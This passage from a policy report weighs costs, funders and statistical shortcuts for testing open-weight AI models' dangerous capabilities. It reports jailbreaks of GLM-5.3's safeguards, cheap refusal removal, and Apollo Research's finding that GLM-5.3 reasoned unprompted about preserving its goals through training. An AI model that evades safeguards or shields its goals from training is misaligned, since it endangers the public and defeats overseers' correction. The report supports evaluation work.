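There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. When the administration settled the framework, open models were less capable than the best closed ones. A review could delay American open-weight releases by weeks while Chinese developers released theirs on schedule, and customers might switch to the Chinese models. The government also doesn't need a developer's permission to test published weights. Cyber-capable open models help defenders as well as attackers.

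However, the argument from lower capability is weaker than it looks, because the framework already has a capability threshold. An open model well below the threshold would fall outside the review without any exemption, so the exemption only affects models that would cross it, and those are the models for which testing before release matters most.

The exemption soon became harder to defend. On 14 August, nine days after it was first reported, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but anyone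 with the weights can repeat the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the release gave both sides of the debate new arguments, since Z.ai took precautions but only temporary ones.

An American review would not have stopped GLM-5.3, so the case for ending the exemption rests on future American models and gets stronger as they approach the frontier. One compromise would be to apply the same threshold to open and closed models but promise open developers a quick answer, given that the Kimi K3 assessment took a week.

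### How UK AISI uses a larger budget

UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's funding but has not published eight times as much about open-weight models. It called its July 2026 study of the gap between open and closed models its first public analysis of the subject, though it had already evaluated earlier open-weight models internally. The British public paid for those tests but, for open-weight models as a group, has seen little more than a summary figure.

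There can be good reasons to keep such results private, including protecting test questions or giving defenders time. But an unpublished evaluation is little help to a hospital or bank deciding whether to prepare, and other evaluators may pay to repeat it without knowing it exists.

In practice, UK AISI picks the open models that look strongest in cybersecurity at release to test, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This gives early warning of what attackers can do, but provides little information about the smaller models that people download most.

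UK AISI's larger budget shows mainly in the depth of its tests, especially the long runs on cyber ranges. CAISI borrowed UK AISI's main range, The Last Ones, for the joint assessment of Kimi K3. This saves CAISI money, since a similar range would cost it about $100,000 in the example budget. Only part of UK AISI's $80 million can go to open-weight evaluations, because it also tests closed models before release, studies safeguards and gives research grants.

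### The European Union makes developers pay

The European Union's AI Act instead puts most of the cost on the developer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, unless their model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense once the weights are public, so the main duties for an open-weight model are evaluation and risk reduction.

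The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties, also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, but it does not require the public to pay for them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require a developer to reduce risks, and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small developers, the maximum is the fixed sum. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and 3 per cent of that is about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. That is roughly 15 per cent of the company's revenue and more than 40 times the cost of the example evaluation. On paper, any developer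 that sells in Europe would save money by paying for the test.

The rules have gaps that matter for open weights. A withdrawal order doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars, so the people who do this fall far below that threshold. The original developer's evaluation is therefore the only one the law requires, so it has to account for what others will do with the model.

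The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, needs its own expertise to judge what developers send it. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, roughly equal to CAISI's annual budget. The work covered software for testing agents and several kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Because the money is spread across so many subjects, it can help the Commission check developers' claims but can hardly fund a full evaluation of every important release.

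### Japan, other countries and the international network

Japan has also started to test Chinese open-weight models. Its AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, published a note and a detailed report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

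South Korea opened an institute in 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, and India announced one in 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. China has a similar network of existing institutions. Chinese rules require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China, but they focus on the content of answers and barely address whether foreigners can weaponize published weights.

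An international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, has published shared practices for measuring AI systems, but it could do more to divide the work of testing. CAISI and UK AISI each tested GLM-5.2 in the same summer, and both CAISI and the Japanese institute tested GLM-5.3. Governments have thus duplicated tests of the most prominent models, although economic theory predicts that each will leave testing to the others. Some repetition is useful because a result is more convincing when two teams reach it by different methods. For example, CAISI and UK AISI both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. But a third or fourth evaluation of the same released version adds less than a first evaluation of a modified version.

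### How much of $10 million a thorough test would take

The table compares the example budget with the two institutes' funding. The budget assumes one new cyber evaluation a year, repeated on four later models, about the pace at which CAISI has been publishing. The last row adds 100 week-long tasks, which cost up to $230,000 in tokens for each of the five open-weight models and $425,000 for the closed comparison model, plus $600,000 for one expert to attempt each task.

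| Programme | Cost | Share of CAISI's $10 million | Share of UK AISI's $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cyber evaluation | $355,000 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Repeating it on one later model | $110,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| First evaluation and four repeats | $795,000 | 8% | 1% |
| The same with week-long tasks | $2.97 million | 30% | 3.7% |

CAISI can afford a decent cyber evaluation of every leading open-weight model. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out the three modified versions included in the example budget. Renting servers to test them would cost about $51,000, or half a per cent of CAISI's annual funding. If CAISI does not test such versions, the price of computing is unlikely to be the reason.

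Skilled staff are a more plausible constraint. The first evaluation takes 15 person-months of specialist work, only 2.5 per cent of what 50 people can do in a year. But if four of the 50 can build a cyber range, the six person-months it requires would take up an eighth of their year. The same people also have to test closed models, write standards and help other agencies buy AI systems. CAISI has had two changes of director and several departures, and it may find it harder to replace such people than to pay them.

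Money is a constraint for the more ambitious programme, which would take 30 per cent of CAISI's budget, a lot to spend on one kind of danger. Laboratory trials in biology would add at least $240,000 each just to pay the participants, and five of them would take another 12 per cent of the budget. Members of the House have asked for more funding for CAISI in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), and OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase it. A draft bill would authorise $100 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. With that much, CAISI could run the whole programme, including the biology trials, for about 4 per cent of its budget, though it would still need permission to publish the results.

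## Testing paid for by nonprofits, universities, companies and developers

Some private evaluators now have more money than CAISI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISI's annual budget, according to METR's *Updates*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from October. Neither organisation exists mainly to test open-weight models, so how much testing these models get depends on what else the money has to cover.

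### Nonprofits and free tokens

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and UK AISI, plus a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to such gifts if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding.

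In November 2025 METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It has since raised nearly five times that, though the commitments may cover several years.

METR tested open-weight models fairly often in 2025. It measured the time horizons of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. In one study of six models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 releases were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. But from December 2025 to May 2026, it added eight closed models to its public list and no open-weight ones. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also skipped some important closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

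The cost of the measurement can't explain the gap. METR makes about 1,000 attempts, six at each task, and needs at least one to two weeks. If each attempt used 10 million tokens, the attempts would cost $4,600 at GLM-5.2's price. Two people working on the test for two weeks would add about $15,000 at the salaries in the example budget. For $71 million, METR could do this about 3,600 times. For an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stores none of METR's private test questions. That takes staff time, which METR seems to be shorter of than money.

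Free credits also encourage evaluators to choose closed models. Developers give METR credits for using their models, and these can be large. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that attackers stole a key to METR's account in March and used $600,000 of these credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. At list prices, the test of 70 narrow cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt costs $14,900 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $8,050 with GLM-5.2. An evaluator with free credits from Anthropic pays nothing for the first but must still pay $8,050 for the second. A hosting company could remove this disadvantage cheaply by donating inference.

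Evaluators with access to unreleased models also take on obligations. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and its rules also cover funding and relationships with developers. Evaluators of published weights can avoid most of these obligations, but they still have to protect their test questions and any dangerous findings.

Epoch AI gets its money from fewer sources. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than 95 per cent of the donations whose amounts Epoch AI discloses. In July 2026 it gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for computing, enough for about 75 tests like the $8,050 one. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have trouble replacing the money.

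Epoch AI also sells its services. Its clients have included Google DeepMind and xAI, which paid it to evaluate models, and OpenAI, which paid it to develop the FrontierMath benchmark. None of the leading Chinese developers appears on its client list. Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants and puts most of the profit into public research. Closed developers may therefore be helping to pay for public tests of open-weight models, such as the one in which GLM 5.3 wrote Firefox exploits. Epoch AI asks for full editorial control of what it publishes, but it invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it would have a financial interest in the industry even if donations paid for all its work.

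Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a report on GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A government test of hacking ability would not have found this behaviour. Open-weight models suit studies like Apollo's because anyone who runs one can read its full reasoning, whereas closed developers often show users only a summary.

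Smaller nonprofits cover more specialised questions. FAR.AI studied Llama and Qwen models with their safeguards removed. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the company's current evaluators.

Donor funding also has a political drawback. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. People who distrust a donor are less likely to be persuaded by a finding against a Chinese or American open-weight model.

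### Why a university leaderboard stopped adding models

Researchers at Princeton University lead the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which spent about $40,000 testing nine models once each. By April 2026 it had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, according to the EvalEval Coalition's article on Hugging Face.

Results from single runs were too noisy. The coalition cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate can fall from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent if it has to succeed on all eight runs. The tests also had faults. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks on the original airline version of that benchmark. HAL removed one scaffold in December 2025 after finding that it leaked data. On two other benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40 per cent of runs.

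Cost is only part of the explanation. Running everything eight times would have raised the bill to about $320,000, which few university groups could pay. But even if a donor had given HAL the full amount, all eight runs would have used the same faulty environments. Researchers first had to spend time reading the logs and repairing the tests.

A university group can still do a lot with a small grant if it picks the right tests. The table shows what $10,000 would buy, using the prices given earlier for servers and cyber tests and the coalition's prices for the rest.

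| Test | Price | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing the results of 45 papers) | Up to $510 per run | At least 19 runs |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Up to $2,829 per run | At least 3 runs |
| PaperBench (rebuilding 20 machine-learning papers) | About $9,500 per run | 1 run |
| 70 cyber tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 | $8,050 | 1 full test |
| The same with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $210 | 47 full tests |
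| Three servers for a large modified model | $1,700 per day | Just under 6 days |

The prices for GLM-5.2 should roughly hold for its successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's rates per million tokens as $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. At these rates, the long run in the earlier price example would cost about $43, close to the $46 estimated for GLM-5.2.

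A group with $10,000 can therefore test a large open-weight model as released, but not compare many models on the hardest benchmarks. The coalition estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. The group also cannot test large modified models unless the university has its own chips. Six days is too short to set up the servers, fix problems and complete the tests.

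Small modified models are a better fit. Casper and colleagues estimate that one attempt at modifying a model costs tens of dollars, so a group could make 100 attempts for a few thousand dollars. It could learn which methods of removing safeguards work best, then give the best two or three to an institute that can afford to try them on a larger model. The results might not carry over perfectly to the larger model, but the institute would waste less server time.

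### What commercial testers sell

Artificial Analysis publishes rankings of AI models by ability, speed and price. Its main rankings are free, and it earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking. Surge AI, which also sells training data to AI developers, tests agents on work such as tax and healthcare administration. On one leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the open-weight GLM 5.3 scored 21.4 per cent, close to the 22 per cent of OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.9 per cent and Mistral Large 3 scored zero.

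A business can easily estimate what a ranking of models is worth to it. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on inference, and a ranking helps it find an equally good model that costs a quarter less. The company would save $500,000 a year, so it would gladly pay $50,000 for the ranking. Testing whether a model is dangerous would save it little or nothing. It might want the results out of conscience or fear of bad publicity, but it could also wait for a government to publish them.

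Developers benefit from rankings too. Z.ai included a score from Artificial Analysis in the model card for GLM-5.3, the document that accompanies the weights. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769 on a test of professional work, which put it first among the eight models compared, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,743. Customers have more reason to trust the score because Z.ai didn't run the test itself.

Commercial testing covers cyber capability better than other dangers because finding software flaws is also useful to defenders. Security companies will pay to know which model is best at it. There is no comparable legitimate market for help with biological weapons, so a commercial tester would need a government, an insurer or a developer to pay for that test.

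Commercial testers may also have a stake in the results. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) warned that companies that sell data to developers and also rank their models face financial conflicts of interest, and that their rankings can be biased even when they act in good faith. If a developer buys training data from a tester, its model might score higher on that tester's benchmark because the training tasks resemble the test.

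### What developers publish at release

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, gives results on three cyber benchmarks and notes that the model's ability to hack developed faster than the company expected. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours and GLM-5.2 solved 39. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

CAISI had measured 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, three points below Z.ai's figure. The set-ups probably differed, so this agreement makes Z.ai's cyber results somewhat more credible. But the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores come from single runs, and Z.ai presents all three scores as reasons to choose its model. The card has no results on biology or on how well GLM-5.3's safeguards work. The technical report that Z.ai asks users to cite, *GLM-5* (2026), cannot fill these gaps because it dates from February, six months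 before GLM-5.3 came out.

Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.3 on biology without publishing the results, since the model card also omits the security work the company did during the two-week delay before releasing the weights.

| Model | Weights released | Danger tests the developer published | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Biology and cyber, including modified versions | METR reviewed the methods |
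| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Unconfirmed | CAISI in May, UK AISI in July |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Due by 27 July 2026 | Unconfirmed | UK AISI and CAISI on 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Late August 2026 | Cyber scores; no biology or safeguard results in the model card | CAISI in September, Japan's institute and Apollo in October |
| Large 4 (Mistral) | Late October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
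| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Unconfirmed; the launch featured coding, research and office work | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means a funder should check the launch documents and ask the developer, not that the developer skipped the tests. The same applies to Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The RAND review of earlier releases gives reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't show what any particular developer did later.

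Developers also update models after evaluators have tested them. Z.ai compares GLM-5.3 with a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 0813, which appears to date from 13 August, after CAISI and UK AISI tested the model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators should review and reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an updated version. DeepSeek's update may have changed little, but someone would have to pay for new tests to find out.

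### Closed laboratories and the competition for evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and model designs. METR may publicly object to the removals.

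OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, testing and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

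NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

No leading Chinese open-weight developer appears to have an equivalent. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Meta and Amazon, which both release open weights, but those assessments did not involve embedded teams. An embedded team could be very useful at an open-weight developer because it could watch training and report problems before release.

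These programmes use a lot of scarce labour. Apollo's six people for four months come to 24 person-months. Repeating the example cyber evaluation on a new model takes three person-months, so the same labour would cover eight open-weight releases. If METR's six people stayed for a year, that would be another 72 person-months, enough for 24 releases. This comparison is crude, since an expert in deceptive behaviour can't necessarily build a cyber range. METR's website lists 25 technical staff outside its leadership, so the team at Anthropic could be nearly a quarter of them.

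There is also little sign so far that embedding caused the shortage of open-weight tests. METR had already gone months without adding a new open-weight model to its list of time horizons before either company made its promise. But its work for closed developers was growing in other ways. Between March and early November 2026, METR published eight assessments of particular companies or their models, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI.

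### When the tested company pays

In a CNBC story summarised on the jobs site Simplify, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked of the evaluators, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" The answer differs between evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. METR takes no company money, so donors presumably pay the salaries of its teams at both AI companies, while the companies provide access and tokens. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

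An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to please it. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year, $500,000 of it from one developer. A harsh report could cost the evaluator a quarter of its income, and its staff know this even if the developer never threatens to leave. Losing the same contract would barely affect the income of a firm as large as Accenture, but the firm might still want other business from the developer.

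Unpaid evaluators can depend on a company in other ways. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely permits it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

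One argument for these arrangements is that they get the work done. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can examine their internal monitoring without permission, and METR's staff found new vulnerabilities in each company's systems within three weeks. Readers learned more from those reports than they would have from a fully independent evaluator with no access. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but neither exists yet on the necessary scale.

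This is a good defence of the arrangements at closed developers, but a much weaker one for open-weight models after release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation, but published weights are an exception because a donor can pay for the whole test without involving the developer.

The donor would still have to hire people that closed laboratories also want. Barnes said recruitment was the main limit on METR's growth, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of raising enough money given how much AI companies pay. If the three people in the example budget cost $400,000 a year each instead of $200,000, repeating the cyber evaluation on a new model would cost about $160,000 instead of $110,000. Token prices would have to rise more than sevenfold to add the same $50,000 or so to the cost of testing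 the released version.

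## Using cheaper tests in place of full ones

An evaluator can save money by running only part of a test, but the amount depends on how much of the budget goes to tokens. In the example budget, testing the released version of a new model takes $8,050 in tokens out of a total of about $110,000, so dropping two thirds of the tasks would save only 5 per cent of the total. Tokens for 100 week-long tasks could cost $230,000, and the same cut would then save about $150,000. Shortcuts therefore save the most on long agent tasks, but they also work least well on those tasks.

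### Fewer questions

Many methods of shortening a test draw on item response theory, the approach from educational testing that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks. A fuller version of CAISI's formula adds a term, a, for each task:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, P, rises as the model's ability passes the task's difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 73 per cent if a is 1 and 95 per cent if a is 3. An evaluator learns most from a task when the model has about a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The information is proportional to P × (1 − P), so a task with a 1 per cent chance of success provides 4 per cent as much as one with a 50 per cent chance.

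CAISI assumes that a given lead in points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, but only about 14 per cent of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 5 per cent of the time.

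CAISI has already used the theory to save work. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in one of its benchmarks and estimated a score of 32 per cent for the whole set. Its later table of results gives a margin of error for most scores but none for this one.

Tests with fixed sets of questions allow the largest savings. The EvalEval Coalition's article on Hugging Face reports that tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. Researchers also found that they could run HELM, a large suite of tests from 2022, with 100 to 200 times less computing and keep nearly the same ranking of models. Flash-HELM turned this into a procedure that gives every model a test requiring little computing and uses more only on the leading ones.

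Selecting questions carefully may add little. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of estimating a model's full score from part of a test, using 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Share of tasks kept | Type of test | Random choice | tinyBenchmarks | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Text | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
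| 2% | Agent | 13.3 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| 10% | Text | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | Agent | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% | Text | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | Agent | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

BestRand, the paper's own method, runs a few cheap models on a pool of tasks, draws many random subsets, and keeps the one on which those models' average scores best match their averages on the whole pool. This mainly guards against the occasional very unrepresentative subset. Errors are larger on agent tests, probably in part because these have fewer tasks. For example, a tenth of an 89-task benchmark is only nine tasks.

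In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) proposed testing agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. This filter removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The coalition gives a slightly higher range of 2 to 3.5. On the six benchmarks with cost data, testing a typical agent costs roughly $720, and the filter would save about $450 of that.

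The filter requires five to ten full runs with different agents to identify which tasks to keep. An institute that tests five open-weight models a year would need one to two years to collect those runs, unless other evaluators publish their results task by task. The filter also fails when too few tasks are moderately difficult. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it kept four of 65 tasks.

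When a test involves training models, the coalition knows of no general way to shorten it without changing what it measures. For example, OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench that skips running the agent's code. This cuts the cost from about $9,500 to $4,200, but it also means the test can't show whether the code reproduces the original paper's results.

### Why a good ranking can miss a dangerous model

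Ndzomga found that shortened tests predict agents' ranking much better than their scores. When the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best shortened tests still put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order. But they explained only 65 per cent of the variation in scores on the full test, compared with 90 per cent under easier conditions.

A shortened test that ranks models correctly but gets their scores wrong is fine for a leaderboard but not for a danger threshold. Suppose a government wants a warning about any model that succeeds in more than 10 per cent of a set of attacks, and three models have true success rates of 2, 6 and 12 per cent. A shortened test that is too hard might give them 1, 4 and 8 per cent. The ranking is still correct, but the government gets no warning about the third model.

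Errors like this are likely because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An unusually hard subset therefore lowers most scores together. Ling and colleagues derive the typical size of the shared error, which for a large number of models is approximately:

shared error = √((N − k) ÷ (k × (N − 1))) × σ × √ρ

Here N is the number of tasks in the full test, k is the number kept, σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across tasks, and ρ is the average correlation between models. For models that solve about 10 per cent of tasks, σ is 0.3. If ρ is also 0.3, keeping 10 tasks out of 100 gives a shared error of about 5 points, half the threshold in the example. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error.

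Another problem with the middle-difficulty filter is that it discards the hardest tasks. A task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them, and Ndzomga found that subsets of the hardest tasks ranked agents very badly. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the first success on a task that no earlier model could solve may be the most important result. Ndzomga considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after any major jump.

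A ranking can still help if one of the models already has a full evaluation. If that model is safely below the threshold and the new one does much worse on the same short test, the new one is probably below the threshold too. A small difference is less reassuring, because about one pair in ten comes out in the wrong order.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also keep every task and make fewer attempts. For independent runs, the number needed for a given margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

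runs = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Estimating a model's success rate with a margin of 5 points takes about 384 runs if the rate is 50 per cent, but only about 73 if it is 5 per cent. An evaluator who fixes the number of runs in advance will therefore make too many for some models and too few for others.

The figure of 73 runs is misleading if rare successes matter. A result of 5 per cent, plus or minus 5 points, could mean anything from no ability to success on one attempt in ten. The formula also uses the normal approximation, which assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. For one success in 73 runs, it gives a range from −1.3 to 4.0 per cent, although a success rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.03 to 7.4 per cent, so the approximation also greatly understates how often the model might succeed.

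With no successes in 73 runs, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, even though the true success rate could still be about 4 per cent. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. It also notes that results within an evaluation are often correlated. For instance, an evaluator learns less from five attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of five tasks. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, then 350 runs on 70 tasks give about as much information as 117 independent runs. At a 50 per cent success rate, this increases the margin of error from about 5 percentage points to 9.

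UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for deciding during an evaluation when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works. As results arrive, the software recalculates a 97 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score. By default, it stops once the interval is less than 5 points wide. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks. It can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval.

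Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. It would have cut the number of runs by between 57 and 97 per cent, with scores that differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average. The settings covered mathematics, knowledge questions and writing, but no long agent tasks. Those with pass-or-fail scoring still used roughly 320 to 820 runs. A cyber test with 70 tasks and five attempts at each has only 350 runs, so it might finish before optstop would stop it.

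As a safeguard for rare successes, the tool treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, so it collects more data. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65 per cent, the tool stopped after 120 runs without the safeguard and estimated 2.7 per cent. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8 per cent.

However, Pilditch set the safeguard in that simulation to apply below 10 per cent. The default is 1 per cent, so an early estimate of 2.7 per cent would not trigger it, and the software might still stop too soon. That estimate was too high, but an early run of failures could make an estimate too low. An evaluator looking for rare but dangerous successes should probably raise the setting and try it on old results first. AISI recommends starting with completed evaluations, then having the tool report when it would have stopped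 without stopping anything.

Optstop reduces the number of attempts but not their length. An evaluator can therefore combine it with a high token cap and spend some of the savings on longer attempts at the hardest tasks.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap ones

If a model's scores on different benchmarks move together, an evaluator can run the cheap ones and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 per cent of the possible combinations had a score. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences, and used this to fill in the gaps. In simplified form:

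log-odds of the score ≈ (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂)

The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. A few scores are enough to estimate a new model's u values, and the formula then predicts its score on any benchmark with known v values. With five relatively cheap benchmarks of science, general knowledge, coding and mathematics, the median error was 4.55 points. When the researchers used only earlier data to predict scores for 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points with five known scores.

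Half the predictions were off by more than the median error of 4.55 points. The method also relies on published scores, many of them from developers, so it predicts what a developer would probably report, which may differ from what a careful outsider would measure. If a developer publishes no biology results, the method has little data to use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails and whether its training data included the questions.

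An unusual model's scores are also hard to predict from those of other models. If a developer trains a model heavily on hacking, its mathematics score may barely change. A forecast of its hacking ability based on that score would then be wrong, and this is the kind of model that most needs a full test. Forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing which benchmarks to run than for deciding that a model is safe.

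An evaluator can also extrapolate within one test, from short runs to long ones. If a capability curve rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, raising the token cap from 10 million to 50 million should add about 7 points, which the evaluator can check on a few tasks. Extrapolation works poorly when success requires a minimum number of tokens, such as the 30 million for UK AISI's long corporate attack. Runs capped at 10 million would have produced no completed attacks to extrapolate from.

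### Knowledge quizzes in place of practical trials

A multiple-choice quiz is much cheaper than a practical trial, but it measures what a model knows, while a funder usually wants to know what someone could do with the model's help. The most direct check would compare quiz scores with the results of laboratory trials. Comparisons between quizzes and agent tests are weaker evidence, and they offer little support for using quizzes as a substitute.

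*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The correlation is 0.72, and the best-fitting line is:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

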